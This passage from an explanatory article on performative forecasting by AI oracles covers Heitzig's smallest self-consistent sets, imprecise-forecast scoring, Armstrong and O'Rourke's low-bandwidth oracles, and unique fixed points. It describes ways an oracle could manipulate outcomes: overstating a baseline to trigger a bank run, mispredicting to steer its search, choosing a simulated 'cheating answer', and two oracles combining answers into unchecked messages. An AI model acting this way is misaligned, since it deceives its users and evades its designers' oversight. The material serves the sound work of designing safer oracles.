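Whatever part of C readers act on, even if they act on none of it, the resulting probability must be in C. For example, a headline that quotes only the top of the range can't push the probability outside it. Every number in C must also be the reaction to some part of C. "85% to 95%" now fails because publishing nothing leads to 30%, and "0% to 100%" fails because no forecast brings the chance of a run below 8%.

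If the answer has to be an unbroken range, C must be the smallest range that contains all these reactions. For the bank, exactly three ranges qualify: 10% to 30%, 10% to 60% and 10% to 90%. There were also three accurate single forecasts, but each of these ranges contains the one before it, so 10% to 30% is the smallest.

### Why a smallest answer always exists

The *Knaster–Tarski theorem* guarantees a smallest answer for every audience. Let F(C) be the set of all reactions to parts of C, so that C is strongly self-consistent when F(C) = C. If D contains C, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(D) contains F(C). The theorem applies to any operation that preserves order in this way on a *complete lattice*, a collection in which every group of members has a largest member contained in all of them and a smallest member containing all of them. Sets of probabilities form a complete lattice,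 where these two members are the group's intersection and union.

For the proof, call a set C sealed if F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0% to 100% is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let L be the intersection of all sealed sets.

- L lies inside every sealed set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every sealed C, F(L) lies inside L.
- Applying F once more shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is sealed, and L lies inside it.

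Therefore F(L) = L. Every other strongly self-consistent set is sealed as well, so it contains L.

This rule doesn't require continuity. Suppose the contrarian depositor starts a run if the forecast is below 50%, prevents one if it is 50% or higher, and does nothing if there is no forecast. No single probability is accurate for him, but the set containing just 0% and 100% is self-consistent. Publishing nothing leads to 0%, publishing 0% leads to 100%, and publishing 100% or both numbers leads back to 0%. When the forecast has no effect, the smallest self-consistent set contains only the ordinary forecast. Like Deutsch's maximum-entropy rule, this rule is fixed in advance, but it can't end in a tie, as Deutsch's could with published probabilities.

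### Computing the answer

To find the smallest set, the oracle can start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly. For the bank, the first round gives 30%, the reaction to silence. The second adds 24.6%, the reaction to "30%". The third adds 19.5%, the reaction to "24.6%" alone, and 22.0%, the reaction to "30%" and "24.6%" together. Each round has to cover every subset of the numbers found so far, so the set can grow very quickly, to as many as 4 numbers after the third round, 16 after the fourth and 65,536 after the fifth.

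Even infinitely many rounds may not produce a consistent answer. Suppose depositors look only at the bottom of whatever the newspaper publishes. The rounds then produce 30%, 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and so on, approaching 10% without reaching it. If the newspaper published all these numbers at once, depositors would react to the bottom of the list, 10%, and the chance of a run would be 10%, which is not on the list. Heitzig fixes this by allowing only *closed* sets, which include any number that their members approach. He proves that the rounds then converge on the smallest closed answer, provided that a small change in the published set causes only a small change in the reaction.

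Closed sets can still be awkward to publish. In Heitzig's startup example, with a baseline of 40%, the smallest closed set runs from 10% to about 26% and also includes isolated values such as 27%, 31% and 40%. He therefore also works out a version that allows only unbroken ranges.

With ranges, the calculation reduces to a single sequence of numbers if two conditions hold. First, raising a single forecast must never lower the resulting probability or make it jump. Second, publishing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The smallest range then runs from the baseline to the fixed point the newspaper would reach if it started at the baseline and repeatedly printed the probability that its last forecast produced. For the bank, this range runs from 30% down to 10%.

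The bank meets the condition on ranges, because the midpoint of a range is one of the numbers in it. It breaks the condition on single forecasts, because raising the forecast from 0% to 0.7% makes a run very slightly less likely. This violation is harmless, because the reaction function rises throughout the interval from 10% to 90% and the calculation stays within that interval.

Rounding makes the procedure stop. If the oracle rounds every range outwards to whole percentages, the lower end goes from 30% to 24%, 19%, 15%, 12% and 10%, and stays there. Heitzig proves that a computer can use a similar method to find the answer for several linked probabilities, and that the rounded answer always contains the exact one. But his theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer will find it quickly. For two linked probabilities and a precision of one percentage point, his upper limit on the number of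 rounds is about two trillion, and each round may have to examine every part of the current set.

### Is the answer any use?

The range from 10% to 30% leaves out two self-fulfilling forecasts, 60% and 90%. Heitzig considers this right for someone who starts from the baseline, since they would never reach either. He also offers an *even-handed* variant, which is the smallest self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. For the bank, this set is 10% to 90%. It is strongly self-consistent, but the rule about running from the baseline to a fixed point doesn't produce it, because the sequence from 30% can't cross 60%.

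| Baseline | Published range | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 30% | 15.8% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | 29.3% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | 77.7% |
| 30%, even-handed variant | 10% to 90% | 47.6% |

A depositor can do little with a forecast of "10% to 90%", and publishing it makes a bank run more likely than publishing nothing would (47.6% against 30%). Heitzig replies to the charge of vagueness that the smallest self-consistent set covers everything only when no narrower set is self-consistent, so readers at least learn something about the question from a useless answer.

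That reply works for the contrarian with the sharp threshold, but less well where the oracle already had no choice. If people respond to a forecast of p by causing a run with probability 1 − p, 50% is the only accurate forecast, but with a baseline of 30%, the method replaces it with "30% to 70%". In the town where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, it would replace the only accurate forecast, 40%, with "30% to 40%". In both cases, the forecast becomes less precise without any reduction in the oracle's discretion.

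The basic version is also very sensitive to the baseline. Raising the baseline from 59% to 61% replaces a range that reaches down to 10% with one that reaches up to 90%, and more than doubles the chance of a run. To estimate the baseline, the oracle has to work out what would happen if it published nothing, which is the same question the counterfactual oracle answers. A predictor optimizing for a bank run could therefore cause one by overstating the baseline by two points, without having to choose among fixed points.

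How people react to ranges matters just as much. Suppose a vague forecast alarms depositors, so that each percentage point of width adds a point to the chance of a run, up to 100%. Publishing "10% to 30%" then leads to a 35.8% chance, which is outside the range. Widening the range raises the chance further, and the chance stays above the upper end until the range reaches "10% to 100%", the only self-consistent answer. If each point of width adds only half a point, the answer is "10% to 30%" again. The oracle therefore needs a model of how people respond to vagueness. Learning this from experience is slow, because each event shows only the reaction to the range that was published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

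Somebody also has to choose the rule. Heitzig calls the decision between the basic and even-handed versions a real modelling decision, and designers must decide as well whether to allow scattered sets or only ranges. Some plausible rules fail. With a baseline of 55%, a designer might publish the range up to the nearest stable fixed point, "55% to 90%". But "55%" on its own leads to 53.8%, so this range isn't strongly self-consistent. The designers' choice is still easier to inspect than the oracle's, since they make it once, in public, before anyone knows the question. Heitzig offers the smallest set as one of the auditable rules that the Scientist AI's scaffold could use to choose among consistent forecasts. (Where no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish one that misses by about as little as possible.)

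### Rewarding a set

An oracle that publishes sets is hard to train with scores. If it earned points whenever its range contained the truth, it would always publish "0% to 100%", and a bonus for narrow ranges would encourage false precision. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no ordinary scoring rule solves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%, a solution would have to make reporting that range at least as good as any other report for every probability in the range, and sometimes better. The only rules that never penalise honesty give every report the same score.

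Singh and colleagues get around this by adding chance. After the forecaster reports a range, the user draws random weights for its two ends. If the weights are three quarters and one quarter, "50% to 70%" becomes 55%. The user acts on that number, and the forecaster receives a share of the benefit. The forecaster knows how likely each weighting is but not which one will come up, so misreporting either end reduces its share on average. They prove that honesty is then the unique best policy, as long as each probability has a different best action. Their proof takes the forecaster's beliefs as given, but a performative forecaster can change the probabilities by reporting a different range.

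Heitzig avoids scoring sets. A neural network predicts one probability for each set that the newspaper might publish, and a separate search program uses these predictions to find the smallest self-consistent set. The network's prediction for the published set is an ordinary probability, so a proper scoring rule can grade it. This works only if training never adjusts the network for its effect on the search. Otherwise the network could learn to mispredict reactions in ways that steer the search towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

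### A shorter list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a much simpler restriction. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only messages shorter than that.

Armstrong simulated this with the reaction function that has fixed points at −2 and 4 and a cheating answer near 2.5. The oracle could announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tried them in turn for 1,000 rounds, then spent the other 9,000 rounds repeating the one with the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs and on −3 in the rest. Both have an average loss of 1, because the outcomes average −2 but scatter when the oracle announces −2, and −3 always leads to −4. The oracle that found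 the cheating answer used the same procedure with 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1.

The list of eleven options was safe because it left out 2.5. A list in steps of 0.5 has only 21 entries but includes 2.5, so safety depends on which answers are listed, and the designers have to recognise the dangerous ones. The short list also didn't stop the oracle from choosing among fixed points. It never settled on 4, where the loss is 16, because it selected outcomes that are easy to predict. At the bank, a list containing only "10%" and "90%" rules out a manipulative message, but the oracle can still determine whether there will probably be a run.

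Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit. They think the worst questions for such an oracle are those where it can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. But they find a way to handle some questions where the answer affects the result. For example, if a funder asks which research project will succeed, the funding itself will help the chosen project. They propose that the funder also support a project picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its own choice does.

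Answers that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers, and ask two oracles for five bits each. Together the oracles can produce 1,024 messages, which nobody has checked. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke would run the second oracle only after the first has been scored and shut down. They also reward an oracle only for its current answer, so that it gains nothing from spreading a plan over many questions.

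### Asking only where one answer is accurate

The most direct way to deny the oracle a choice is to ask it only questions with a single accurate answer. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a model that reports fixed points only where "a unique desirable fixed point exists". If people's reactions to a change in the forecast move the outcome by less than that change (L below 1), there is only one fixed point, so an oracle trained to find fixed points has no choice to make.

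That fixed point may still be undesirable. Imagine a nervous town where runs happen on 10% of days without a forecast, but any forecast alarms people, so that f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p. L is only 0.5, and the single accurate forecast is 90%. A designer can check for this in advance, because the fixed point is at most |f(a) − a| / (1 − L) away from the baseline a. In the nervous town, printing the baseline of 10% would raise the chance of a run to 50%. Dividing this 40-point shift by 0.5 gives a maximum distance of 80 points, which is the distance from 10% to 90%. With the same L, if printing the baseline shifted the chance of a run by only one point, the accurate forecast would be within two points of the baseline.

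The check requires a reliable value for L, which can grow as more people come to trust the oracle. L also matters for forecasters who publish sets of answers. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a standard method that uses a predictor's past errors to build sets containing the right answer with a chosen frequency, say 90%. It examines whether the sets still achieve that frequency once people's reactions to the predictor have settled at a fixed point. If L is 1 or more, no method based on finite data can guarantee this in every case without sometimes falling back on the set of all possible answers. If L is below 1, informative sets are possible, but in the worst case their coverage falls short by an amount that shrinks only like 1/((1 − L)√n) with n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping this shortfall the same when L rises from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore takes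 about 25 times as much data.

Designers can also lower L on purpose by sometimes withholding the forecast. Suppose the newspaper fails to appear on a random 20% of days, and runs then happen at the baseline rate of 30%. Averaged over all days, the chance of a run is 0.06 + 0.8f(p). The steepest slope falls from 1.245 to 0.996, and there is one accurate forecast instead of three, at about 16.9%. But it is accurate only as an average over all days. On the days when depositors read it, runs happen 13.6% of the time, so the newspaper gets a unique answer by printing a forecast that is slightly too high for everyone who sees it.
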